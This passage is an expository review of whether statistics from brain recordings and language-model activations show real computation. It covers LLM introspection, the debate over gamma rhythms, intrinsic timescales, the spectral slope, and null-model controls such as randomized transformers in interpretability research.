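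In both studies, people reported states that accompany a brain signal. This is enough for a researcher who wants to know which states accompany the signal. For Churchland, it would be enough only if the reported state turned out to be identical to the neural activity. A scalp recording is a poor candidate for this identity because it sums the activity of many neurons, and different patterns of activity can produce the same recording.

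### A lighter definition for language models

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, avoid much of this dispute by using what they call a lightweight definition of introspection. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition covers states that aren't thoughts and doesn't require direct access to them. It fits theories like Carruthers's, in which people also know their own minds by interpretation.

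Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two reports by Google's Gemini models. In one, the model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, claiming to have "read the poem aloud several times". They do not count this as introspection, because the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

In the other, they set the sampling temperature to 0.5 or 1.5 and had the model write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether the temperature was low or high. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At the high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". They accept these as minimal cases of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence's style, which the model used to work out its answer. Song and colleagues' definition excludes these cases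 because it requires privileged access.

Zakharova makes a related objection in *Missing the Subject*. A person who feels hungry may be wrong that the feeling is hunger, but they cannot sensibly wonder whose feeling it is. A model that judges from a sentence that the temperature was high could make the same judgement about another model's sentence, so it can sensibly ask whether the high temperature was its own. Zakharova compares the model to a person who rereads a muddled paragraph and concludes that the writer must have been anxious. The conclusion may be right, but the person could have reached it just as easily if someone else had written the paragraph.

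This objection applies more strongly to the model in the temperature experiment than to the people in the alpha experiments. A participant who guesses from feeling relaxed may be wrong about alpha, but has no doubt that they are the one who is relaxed. The model had only the text as evidence.

Zakharova also argues that language models lack a lasting subject that could introspect. A stored conversation resembles a diary more than a memory, and even a detailed diary of a fictional character doesn't mean the character exists. This argument is less decisive because, as Zakharova acknowledges, a subject that existed only for a moment might still introspect. Another objection is that the lightweight definition covers ordinary self-monitoring, which is common in systems that clearly don't introspect.

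Even under the lightweight definition, a correct report of autocorrelation might not count as introspection. The sampling temperature affects the text that the model reads, but autocorrelation may have no effect on anything. A model that inferred high autocorrelation from its repetitive text would be detecting a cause of the autocorrelation, and the autocorrelation itself would not have caused the report.

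## The dispute over the function of brain rhythms

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the rhythms in brain recordings play a part in thinking or are by-products of it. They use statistics much like those computed from language models, and have also run many experiments in which they stimulate the brain to see what changes. Most of the dispute concerns the gamma rhythm, at about 30 to 90 hertz (cycles per second).

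### What an electrode adds up

When one neuron excites another, positive ions flow into the receiving cell at the synapse, the junction between them, and leave the fluid outside slightly negative. A fine electrode inside the brain can record such voltage changes as a local field potential (LFP). An EEG electrode on the scalp picks up the same currents through brain tissue and skull, which make the signal about ten times smaller, according to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, a history of gamma research. The currents can add up at such a distance because the main excitatory cells of the cortex, the pyramidal cells, lie parallel to one another. *Electrophysiological correlates of the BOLD signal for EEG‐informed fMRI* notes that the EEG therefore mainly reflects slow synaptic currents rather than the brief spikes neurons use to signal to each other.

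Even parallel currents largely cancel if they fluctuate independently. Brake, Duc and colleagues (2024), in *A neurophysiological basis for aperiodic EEG and the background spectral trend*, simulated 16 billion neurons with unrelated inputs and got a signal with roughly a ten-thousandth of the power of a real EEG. A correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12 between the signals of neighbouring neurons was enough to close the gap. The formula for the variance of a sum explains why so little is needed. For N neurons with variance s² and an average correlation of ρ,

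$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\right) = N s^2\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

With 10,000 neurons and a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the variance of the summed signal is about 1,000 times what it would be if the neurons were independent. An EEG therefore mostly records activity that neurons share and loses almost everything each does separately.

*The neurogenesis of P1 and N1* points out that different kinds of synaptic activity can also produce identical recordings. For example, excitation near the top of a pyramidal cell makes the fluid there negative relative to the fluid near the bottom, and so does inhibition near the bottom. Researchers who study language models don't have this problem when recording, because they can read every component of every activation, but they lose that detail when they reduce the trajectory to one number.

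van Bree, Levenstein and colleagues, in *Decoupling Measurements and Processes*, argue that the question of whether brain rhythms are by-products is badly posed, because "rhythm" can refer to a recording or to a physical process. A recording has no effect on the neurons it came from. The electric field that it measures might have one, and the synaptic currents and spikes that produce the field certainly do. Someone who learned to report their own alpha rhythm would likewise have to be responding to one of these processes, never to the EEG. An autocorrelation that a researcher's script computes is also a measurement, and the same question arises about what in the model corresponds to it.

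### Communication through coherence

Pascal Fries proposed the best-known functional theory, communication through coherence, in 2005 and revised it in *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015). Coherence measures how consistently two signals keep the same relation at a given frequency, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each gamma cycle, a group of excitatory neurons fires, inhibitory neurons respond a few milliseconds later, and the group falls silent until the inhibition fades. Input that arrives just before the inhibition can make the group fire, but the same input a few milliseconds later has little effect. A sending group whose bursts regularly arrive in this window therefore gets through, while a competitor with different timing does not. Attention could select one stimulus over another by synchronizing the right groups, without changing the connections between them.

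A simple calculation shows how much the timing could matter. Suppose the sender's firing rate and the receiver's excitability both oscillate around an average of 1, with swings of size a and b, and the sender's bursts arrive out of step by a phase φ. The average effect of the input is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_t\big[(1+a\cos\omega t)(1+b\cos(\omega t-\varphi))\big] = 1+\frac{ab}{2}\cos\varphi$$

If both swing down to zero (a = b = 1), well-timed input has an effect of 1.5 and badly timed input 0.5, a threefold difference. If both swing by only 20%, the difference is about 4%, although a neuron's firing threshold could amplify it. The benefit disappears if the two groups have different frequencies, because φ then drifts through every value. The theory therefore works only if the rhythms are fairly strong and their frequencies match.

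A finding in the visual cortex of cats inspired this line of research. In 1989 Wolf Singer and Charles Gray reported that neurons up to 7 millimetres apart synchronized their spikes to within milliseconds when a continuous contour activated them. Singer proposed that synchrony marks which neurons are responding to parts of the same object.

Gregoriou, Gotts and colleagues (2009) provided some of the most cited evidence for Fries's theory in *High-Frequency, Long-Range Coupling Between Prefrontal and Visual Cortex During Attention*. They recorded from the frontal eye field, which helps direct attention, and V4, which processes visual features, in monkeys. When a monkey attended to a stimulus that both recording sites responded to, the two areas became more strongly coupled, especially at gamma frequencies. The coupling seemed to start in the frontal eye field, and V4 followed 8 to 13 milliseconds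 later, about half a cycle at 50 hertz. Gregoriou and colleagues suggest that this delay, given the travel time between the areas, lets spikes arrive when the receiving neurons are most excitable. But V4 would also lag if it were simply receiving rhythmic input, whether or not the timing made that input more effective.

The mechanism also has theoretical limits. Akam and Kullmann (2012), in *Efficient “Communication through Coherence” Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, modelled a receiver that could pick out one signal among distracting ones only if the target's oscillation differed from those of the distractors in strength, phase or frequency. If the distractors oscillated in the same band without any fixed relation to the target, they sometimes arrived in the open window by chance, and accuracy fell severely.

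### Gamma as a by-product of balancing excitation

Bjorn Merker argued in a 2013 review that gamma indicates only that a piece of cortex is active. In *Cortical Gamma Oscillations* (2016), Merker starts from the fact that pyramidal cells mostly excite one another. Unchecked, their activity would grow into something like an epileptic seizure. Inhibitory neurons, about a fifth of the total, prevent this by responding to each rise in excitation. They respond after a short delay, so the circuit overshoots and oscillates at gamma frequencies, even in slices of cortex kept alive in a dish.

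Merker compares gamma to the blood-oxygen signal in functional MRI. Blood oxygen changes in one region when a person reads and in another when they move a hand, so the signal's location indicates which function is active, but the blood does not perform that function. On his account, the many correlations between gamma and attention or memory arise in the same way.

Merker also makes a stronger claim, that gamma could not have a cognitive role. He relies on recordings by Bassam Atallah and Massimo Scanziani in which the strength of each gamma cycle followed the momentary level of excitation. A large cycle also delayed the next one, so cycles lasted from 12 to over 40 milliseconds. He concludes that excitation fixes the amplitude, frequency and phase of gamma, so none of them could carry other information.

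This conclusion doesn't follow. An event can be completely determined by earlier events and still affect later ones. Merker grants that inputs arriving close together are more likely to make a neuron fire, which is part of the mechanism that Fries relies on. His argument does show that gamma's existence can be explained without a cognitive purpose.

In *Contrast dependent changes in Monkey V1 gamma frequency undermine its reliability* (2010), Supratim Ray and John Maunsell tested whether gamma is regular enough for its proposed functions. They recorded from 96 electrodes in the primary visual cortex (V1) of two monkeys while showing them striped patches at different contrasts. The gamma frequency rose from about 38 hertz at 25% contrast to about 53 hertz at full contrast. Two groups of neurons, one at each frequency, would drift through every possible phase relation once every 67 milliseconds.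 When the contrast varied across a single large patch, sites only 0.4 millimetres apart had significantly different frequencies. Gamma also made up less than a few percent of the signal's total power on average.

These results cast doubt on both requirements of the theory, because the rhythm is weak and its frequency varies even within one object. Ray and Maunsell regard gamma as a resonance between excitation and inhibition, and they argued for this view again in a 2015 review, *Do Gamma Oscillations Play a Role in Cerebral Cortex?* A later circuit model, *The stabilized supralinear network accounts for the contrast dependence*, reproduces the rise in frequency from interactions between excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

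Different natural frequencies do not always prevent synchrony, however, because connected oscillators pull on each other. For two weakly coupled oscillators whose natural frequencies differ by Δf, a standard equation for the phase difference is

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = 2\pi\,\Delta f - K\sin\varphi$$

where K is the strength of the coupling. If 2πΔf is smaller than K, the phase difference settles at a constant value and the two run at the same frequency. If it is larger, they drift but linger near one phase relation. *A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1* reports that frequency differences regulated synchrony in this way between sites 1 to 6 millimetres apart, where the contrast differed by up to about 43%. The variable frequency might then be useful, because it would let similar parts of an image synchronize while dissimilar parts drift.

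Frequencies can also change together across areas. Roberts (2013) recorded from V1 and the neighbouring area V2 while varying the contrast. Gamma frequency rose by about 25 hertz in both areas, but they remained coherent at every contrast. Coherence therefore doesn't require a fixed frequency. However, V2 may have been receiving V1's gamma rhythm rather than producing its own.

### Coherence that results from communication

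Schneider, Broggini and colleagues (2021) developed this possibility in *A Mechanism for Inter-Areal Coherence through Communication Based on Connectivity and Oscillatory Power*. A field potential mainly reflects synaptic input, so the recording from a receiving area contains a copy of the sender's rhythm even if no neuron there has changed its firing. Call the sender's signal S and the receiver's own unrelated activity N. The recording in the receiving area is then wS + N, where w depends on the strength of the connection. At each frequency, the coherence C between the two recordings is

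$$C^2 = \frac{w^2 P_S}{w^2 P_S + P_N}$$

where P is the power of each signal. Suppose w is 0.2 and the two powers are equal. The coherence is 0.20. If the power of the sender's rhythm rises tenfold, the coherence rises to 0.53, although the connection is no more effective than before and the receiver has no oscillation of its own.

Schneider and colleagues found that changes in power explained changes in coherence between frontal and parietal cortex, and between V1 and the relay that sends it signals from the eyes. Optogenetic experiments, which use light to control genetically modified neurons, indicated that coherence depends mainly on synaptic input rather than on whether the rhythm entrains the receiving neurons' spikes. This weakens the evidence from Gregoriou's monkeys, because attention may have raised coherence simply by strengthening the sender's gamma.

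Attention also shifts the gamma frequency in V1. Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, used models to show that this shift can largely determine how much the coherence changes. Experimenters must therefore account for both the power and the frequency of the sender's rhythm before attributing better communication to coherence. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence*, which surveys the theory and this reversal of it, acknowledges that there is still no definitive causal evidence for communication through coherence.

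A more recent circuit theory, *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, derives both coherence and effective communication from normalization, a process in which neurons scale their responses by the activity of their neighbours. Normalization makes the circuit resonate at certain frequencies. In the model, V1 influences V2 most strongly at the frequencies where the two areas are most coherent. Coherence would then be an excellent sign of communication for an outside observer, even if it played no part in causing that communication.

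Experiments on the whole human brain have not settled the dispute. In *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain*, Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues (2026) tested several proposed mechanisms against magnetic recordings of people's brains. They attribute the continuing lack of consensus to how rarely anyone had run such tests.

### Driving gamma with light

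Experimenters can test whether a rhythm has effects by imposing one. In *Driving Fast-Spiking Cells Induces Gamma Rhythm and Controls Sensory Responses* (2009), Jessica Cardin and colleagues made a class of inhibitory neurons in mouse cortex sensitive to light. Flashes at around 40 hertz made these neurons fire in step and increased gamma power in the LFP. Driving excitatory neurons amplified slower rhythms instead. They then moved a whisker in the same way at different points in the gamma cycle. The size of the response and the precision of its timing depended on when the whisker moved.

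This is direct evidence for the window of excitability that Fries's theory requires. But the flashes forced many inhibitory neurons to fire together, which made the rhythm stronger and more regular than natural gamma. The experiment also involved only one area in anaesthetized animals, so it could not show that two areas use the window to select what they communicate. It also did not show that the LFP itself has any role, because the light changed the timing of inhibition and the LFP changed along with it.

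*For things needing your attention* (2015), a review of gamma in perception, reports a later experiment in which driving the same class of neurons at gamma frequencies helped animals detect hard-to-perceive stimuli, the kind that benefit most from attention. The review cites this as support for the idea that gamma amplifies signals, but leaves open whether animals normally rely on gamma to detect such stimuli.

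To test whether brain rhythms have a function, an experimenter would have to remove the natural rhythm without altering anything else. Singer and Effenberger (2025), in *Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks*, doubt that this is feasible, because changing one variable in such a densely connected network changes how the whole network behaves. Although Singer has defended the importance of synchrony since the 1980s, he and Effenberger concede that no experiment has yet given causal evidence that oscillations are functionally relevant.

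### Electric fields that shift spikes

The electric field itself might also influence neurons, without any synapse. In *Ephaptic Coupling of Cortical Neurons* (2011), Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex while recording from inside the cells. The fields changed the voltage across the membrane by less than half a millivolt, but neurons that were already firing began to time their spikes to the field, particularly when it fluctuated below 8 hertz.

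van Bree and colleagues collect estimates of how strong a field has to be and how strong natural fields are:

| Field | Strength (volts per metre) |
|---|---|
| Needed to make a quiet neuron fire | 20–100 |
| Enough to shift the timing of spikes | 0.2–0.5 |
| Slow waves in the cortex | 1–2 |
| Sharp waves and ripples in a healthy hippocampus | 2–20 |
| Epileptic discharges in the hippocampus | nearly 70 |

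The brain's natural electric fields can be strong enough to shift spikes, at least during slow waves and in the hippocampus. In one experiment, activity continued to spread along a slice of hippocampus after researchers had blocked the synapses and the direct electrical junctions between cells. The case is weaker for gamma rhythms, since the effect Anastassiou reported was strongest at low frequencies. A shift in spike timing also doesn't necessarily affect what an animal perceives or does.

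Experiments on people require more steps of inference. In one, an alternating current applied over frontal and parietal areas changed reaction times in a memory task at 6 hertz but not at 35. This shows that the brain responds to an outside current of a certain frequency. Extending the result to natural rhythms requires assuming that the applied field resembles the brain's own in strength and shape and acts by the same mechanism. *Top-down and bottom-up interactions rely on nested brain oscillations* (2025) used magnetic pulses to imitate attention signals from the frontal eye field, and it needs similar assumptions. It reports a causal role for the coupling between the phase of slow rhythms and the strength of fast ones. Its results also fit the proposal that brief phase shifts can select a signal even if coherence is only an outcome of communication.

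### Unavoidable and useful

Singer accepts much of the account of where rhythms come from. In *Neuronal oscillations* (2017), subtitled "Unavoidable and useful?", he writes that the properties of single neurons and the standard wiring of circuits favour rhythmic activity. But he denies that this makes rhythms useless. The circuits that coordinate repetitive movements, for example, use the varied timing patterns that coupled oscillators produce. Metabolism also unavoidably gives off heat, which mammals use to keep warm.

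Since experiments on brains can't isolate the rhythm, Singer and Effenberger built artificial networks in which they could. Each node is a damped oscillator, which responds to input roughly like a weight on a spring:

$$\ddot{x} + 2\gamma\dot{x} + \omega^2 x = \text{input}$$

After each input, a node with low damping γ oscillates near its natural frequency ω, while one with high damping drifts back to rest without oscillating, as nodes in many conventional models do. The networks had to recognize handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time. Oscillating networks learned faster, made fewer errors and coped better with noise than non-oscillating networks with the same number of trainable parameters.

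The task may favour oscillators. When software reads an image row by row, a vertical stroke appears once per row and becomes a regular pulse that an oscillator can be tuned to. Singer and Effenberger chose the natural frequencies with such patterns in mind. They also tested the networks on shuffled pixels, which have no such simple rhythm, and found that giving the nodes different frequencies helped. The simulations show that a network can compute with oscillations, but not that the cortex does.

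The results also suggest that aggregate signals can mislead. Before training, the nodes in the uniform networks oscillated largely in unison. As the networks learned, this global synchrony gave way to more intricate patterns that differed for each digit. An electrode that summed the activity of all the nodes would tend to pick up a weaker rhythm as they fell out of step, because the variance of a sum depends on how correlated its terms are. An observer might conclude that the oscillations had become less important just as the network was learning to use them.

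### Intrinsic timescales

The dispute about gamma concerns spectral power and synchrony. Neuroscientists have also made extensive use of autocorrelation, and here the link to computation is easier to see. In *A Hierarchy of Intrinsic Timescales across Primate Cortex* (2014), John Murray and colleagues counted the spikes of monkey neurons in bins of 50 milliseconds while the animals waited for a task to begin. They then measured how quickly the autocorrelation of the counts decayed with the time between bins:

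$$R(k\Delta) = A\left[e^{-k\Delta/\tau}+B\right]$$

Here Δ is the length of a bin, k is the number of bins between the two counts, and A and B adjust the height of the curve. The intrinsic timescale τ is the time the decaying part takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. It ranged from under 100 milliseconds in some sensory areas to around 300 in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps guide decisions. If we ignore A and B, a timescale of 100 milliseconds corresponds to a correlation of 0.61 between neighbouring bins, and one of 300 milliseconds to 0.85.

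The usual interpretation is that sensory areas must follow rapid changes, while higher areas combine information over longer periods. Other groups have found the same ordering with other methods. *Neuronal timescales are functionally dynamic and shaped by cortical microarchitecture* (2020) found it using 1,772 recording channels on or in the brains of 106 patients. *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation* (2025) found short timescales in the visual and auditory areas of a marmoset and longer ones in frontal areas. However, the timescales in the patients were about ten times shorter than those computed from spikes, so an area's timescale depends on which signal researchers record.

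The choice of analysis can also affect whether a hierarchy appears. *Signatures of hierarchical temporal processing in the mouse visual system* (2024) examines why two earlier analyses of the same mouse recordings disagreed about this. The most likely reason was the range of time delays used in the fits. The hierarchy was robust when the range included delays of more than a second, but vanished when the range was shorter. Averages for an area also hide a lot of variation between neurons. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* describes many neurons with short timescales even in the anterior cingulate cortex.

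A simple model shows when the autocorrelation reveals something that the computation depends on. Suppose that at each step a neuron keeps a fraction a of its previous activity and adds new input:

$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + u_t$$

If the inputs are unrelated to one another, the lag-1 autocorrelation is exactly a. Since a also determines how long the neuron retains its input, changing the autocorrelation would change the neuron's memory. But if the input itself changes slowly, the activity will have a high autocorrelation even when a is zero and the neuron retains nothing.

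A language model's residual stream starts fresh at each token, so it has no equivalent of *a*. High autocorrelation in the residual stream may come from the text, so it is weaker evidence of memory than it would be in this neuron.

Two further findings connect timescales with behaviour. *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* reports that an area's timescales are not fixed. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* (2022), researchers switched off parts of the cortex while mice accumulated evidence for a decision. Every area they tested contributed to the decision, but over different spans of time. This supports the idea that areas specialize in short or long integration, but it doesn't isolate the timescale as the cause, because switching off an area also removes everything else it does.

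### The slope of the power spectrum

The power of an EEG generally falls as frequency rises, roughly in proportion to $1/f^{\beta}$. In *Inferring Synaptic Excitation/Inhibition Balance from Field Potentials* (2017), Richard Gao and colleagues proposed that the steepness of this slope reflects the balance between excitation and inhibition. Inhibitory currents usually fade more slowly than excitatory ones, so more inhibition should add relatively more power at low frequencies and make the spectrum steeper. Gao's team found supporting evidence in the rat hippocampus, where the slope varied with the density of excitatory and inhibitory synapses, and in monkeys under the anaesthetic propofol, which strengthens inhibition.

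Brake and colleagues agree that the durations of synaptic currents shape the spectrum. In their model, the average contribution of one neuron is a sum of two curves:

$$S(f) = \frac{A_1}{1+(2\pi\tau_1 f)^2} + \frac{A_2}{1+(2\pi\tau_2 f)^2}$$

The slower time constant, τ₁, depends on how long inhibitory currents last, and τ₂ depends on how long excitatory currents last. The sizes A₁ and A₂ reflect how much each kind of current contributes. The balance between excitation and inhibition affects these sizes, but other things also affect the curve. In 20,000 simulations, the slope responded consistently to four properties of the neurons, including the duration of inhibitory currents and the strengths of excitatory and inhibitory synapses. The direction of its relation to the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory input depended on how easily current leaked through the cell membrane. Researchers therefore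 cannot tell from a change in slope alone what has changed in the brain.

Brake and colleagues tested the model on 14 people who received propofol, which prolongs inhibitory currents, until they lost consciousness. The estimate of τ₁ rose from 16.7 milliseconds before the infusion to 43.2 just before loss of consciousness, and its increase with dose matched laboratory measurements of the currents. The first curve falls to half its maximum power at a frequency of 1/(2πτ₁), which dropped from about 9.5 hertz to 3.7. The spectrum became steeper, as Gao's account also predicts, so propofol is a poor way to decide between the two accounts. A drug that changed the balance without changing the duration of the currents would be a better test.

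Measuring the slope also raises problems. Researchers usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of power against the logarithm of frequency, and treat its steepness (the exponent) and height as separate quantities. *Education shapes the link between EEG aperiodic components and cognitive aging* (2026) points out that the two can be mathematically linked. If a spectrum pivots around 20 hertz and its exponent rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the fitted power at 1 hertz rises about 4.5-fold, although power at 20 hertz stays the same. Chakravarty, Roy and colleagues (2025) write in *Can we infer excitation-inhibition balance from the spectrum of population activity?* that it is still unclear how far the slope reflects the network properties that define excitation-inhibition balance.

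The correction also changed what the propofol recordings seemed to show about losing consciousness. In the raw data, power in the delta band (0.5 to 3 hertz) climbed gradually during the infusion. After Brake and colleagues removed the part that longer synaptic currents would produce, delta power stayed near its starting level until the person lost consciousness, then rose sharply.

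## Statistics that simple null models reproduce

Brake and colleagues had to estimate how much delta power longer synaptic currents would produce on their own before they could interpret the delta power in their recordings. Null models extend this kind of comparison to any statistic. If a simple process that lacks a certain computation gives the same value as the real system, that value is not evidence for the computation.

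### What a match proves

Bayes' rule makes the reasoning precise. Let C stand for the computation and S for the observed value of the statistic:

$$\frac{P(C\mid S)}{P(\text{not }C\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid C)}{P(S\mid \text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}$$

Suppose autocorrelation is high in 90% of runs of a model that monitors its own processing, and in 85% of runs of a model that doesn't. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.06, so someone who gave self-monitoring a 20% chance before seeing a high value should raise it to only about 21%.

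A match with the null model doesn't disprove the computation either. If a cleaning truck wets the road every morning, a wet road is no evidence of rain, but it may still have rained. If the real value differs from the null model's, that rules out only that null model. When the road is wetter than the truck would leave it, the cause could be a burst pipe rather than rain.

### Brain networks from smooth signals

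Neuroscientists often turn functional MRI scans into networks by linking regions whose signals correlate strongly, then calculate properties such as how tightly the regions cluster. In *Functional brain networks reflect spatial and temporal autocorrelation*, Shinn, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether these properties come from two simpler statistics: how slowly each region's signal changes, and how similar the signals of nearby regions are. Using scans of people at rest, they generated artificial signals that matched each person on both statistics. These signals captured nearly all the reliable variation in the network measures.

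A short calculation shows how slow signals can create links. Two unrelated signals rarely have a correlation of exactly zero, and slow signals stray further from it. If both have a lag-1 autocorrelation of a that fades exponentially at longer lags, the standard error of their correlation over T time points is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+a^2}{1-a^2}}$$

For 300 time points, the correlation between two independent signals has a standard deviation of 0.06 when their lag-one autocorrelation, a, is 0 and 0.12 when a is 0.8. A correlation beyond ±0.2 would therefore arise by chance in about one pair in 2,000 when a is 0, but in about one pair in ten when a is 0.8. As a result, regions with slow signals acquire more links even if they are unrelated.

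Kaneoke, Donishi and colleagues (2012), in *Variance and Autocorrelation of the Spontaneous Slow Brain Activity*, propose a sample-size correction for judging whether such correlations are significant. They also mapped the lag-1 autocorrelation and found that it differed between subdivisions of two brain regions, which they take as a sign of physiological relevance. A network measure may therefore add little to the autocorrelation, even though the autocorrelation reflects something about the brain.

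### Oscillations and rotations

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes many signals by the few patterns that account for most of their variance. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn showed that these patterns can oscillate even when none of the signals does. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that this happens with smooth signals and with brief signals that are shifted copies of one another. In both cases, PCA represents the signals as sums of waves, much as a Fourier transform would.

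A random walk is a simple example. Suppose every component of an activation vector takes an independent random step at each token, so that nothing in the process repeats. For a long walk in many dimensions, the kth principal pattern is nevertheless a wave with k half-cycles, and its share of the variance is approximately

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

When PCA is applied to a long, high-dimensional random walk, the first component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%. Plotted against each other, the two components form a smooth parabola, which a researcher could easily mistake for an organized path from one state to another. An arc in a PCA plot of a model's activations is therefore not evidence of an organized computation until the researcher has compared it with a random walk.

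Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a more general control in *Structure in Neural Population Recordings*. They generated artificial recordings with the same averages as the real ones and the same covariances across neurons, moments and experimental conditions, but otherwise as random as possible. A pattern that is just as strong in the artificial recordings is an expected by-product of those simpler features. In one test, they examined a rotation that neural activity in a monkey's motor cortex seems to follow when the monkey reaches for something. The rotation was stronger in the real recordings, so the covariances alone do not explain it. However, Dyer and Kording point to later work in which jPCA, the method behind the original finding, produced rotations that did not exist, so a result that passes one control can still have another mundane explanation.

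### Power laws without criticality

Some neuroscientists think the brain operates at a critical point, the boundary between activity dying out and activity continuing to spread. Part of their evidence comes from neuronal avalanches, which are bursts of spikes with silence before and after. Theory predicts that at a critical point, the frequency of avalanches falls as a power of their size, with an exponent of 1.5, and as a power of their duration, with an exponent of 2. Avalanches in neurons grown in a dish had exponents of 1.7 for size and 1.9 for duration.

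*Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (Touboul and Destexhe, 2015) reports similar exponents, 1.47 for size and 1.9 for duration, from 2,000 simulated neurons with no connections between them. The neurons fired at random and shared only their firing rate, which drifted randomly and sometimes fell to zero.

The mathematics explains why. Let x be the chance that all the neurons are silent in a given time bin, and suppose it changes slowly. An avalanche lasting τ bins needs a silent bin, τ active ones and another silent bin, which has probability x²(1 − x)^τ. In a large population, the relevant values of x occur in proportion to 1/x. Averaging over them gives

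$$\int_0^1 x^2(1-x)^{\tau}\,\frac{dx}{x} = \frac{1}{(\tau+1)(\tau+2)}$$

For long avalanches this is close to 1/τ², which has the exponent that the theory of critical points predicts. The calculation doesn't involve any interaction between neurons.

The null model failed a stricter test. At a critical point, the average size of an avalanche should grow as a power of its duration, and the other two exponents determine that power. For the unconnected neurons, the power should have been about 1.9, but it was 1.4. The relation between the exponents could therefore be evidence of criticality, even though the individual exponents are not.

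Touboul and Destexhe also simulated field potentials from a partly synchronized network, an unsynchronized network and a set of independent random neurons. All three produced power laws with an exponent close to 1.5, so one could not tell from the power laws in the summed signal whether the neurons were connected.

### A microprocessor with brain-like rhythms

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502 processor as it booted three video games. They averaged transistor switching within regions of the chip, as an electrode averages local brain activity.

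The averaged signals looked much like brain recordings. Their power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, and different regions had different rhythms. Because the chip's design is known, Jonas and Kording could tell that the frequencies and locations of these rhythms were by-products that revealed little about how it processes information. But the chip's operations do depend on its clock, and a separate analysis of all the transistors found patterns that followed the clock. A power spectrum therefore can't be used to determine which of the chip's periodic signals matter to its operation.

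Unlike a null model, the chip really does compute, so it shows that a statistic can accompany a computation and still reveal almost nothing about it. Even rejecting a null model may reveal little. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, as if they switched independently, but a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how many would switch together. This ruled out independent transistors but gave no idea of what the chip was doing.

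Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways. But the chip should be easier to analyse, because it has only one type of transistor and no randomness. They see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful when applied to a brain.

### Interpretable features in untrained transformers

Replacing a language model's learned weights with random numbers, while keeping its architecture, produces a good null model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for a recognizable concept.

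Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of each model, some of which kept the original token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer). They scored features by having a language model explain each one and then use the explanation to judge which words in other texts activated it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from randomized models scored about as well as features from trained ones.

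The scores dropped to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh noise, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared. This suggests that consistent inputs matter more than training for producing features that score well.

Another measure did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low, because many features responded to just one or a few tokens.

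Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the result, blamed the scoring method. Single-word features score well because an explanation like "activates on this word" is trivial to write and easy to check. One commenter noted that Anthropic had already run sparse autoencoders on a random one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic also found many single-word features, but could not make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues largely agree and do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, so the dispute is over what a high average score proves.

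In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to their random starting values, while training the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For making targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Lag-1 autocorrelation has no learned parts to randomize, so its null models have to replace the trajectory or the network that produced it.

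### Probes tested on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Because a standard analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, some of them seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that interpretability research needs similar warnings, and tests probes against networks with random weights.

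At every layer of BERT, an early transformer, a probe for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing, but its performance could not be distinguished from that of probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did better on BERT than on the randomized copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already present in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

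A third test examined whether Pythia-160m represents where places are. A probe trained on the embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the embeddings passed through random layers, a probe explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. If the trained model had been compared only with guessing, information already in the embeddings would have appeared to come from its layers.

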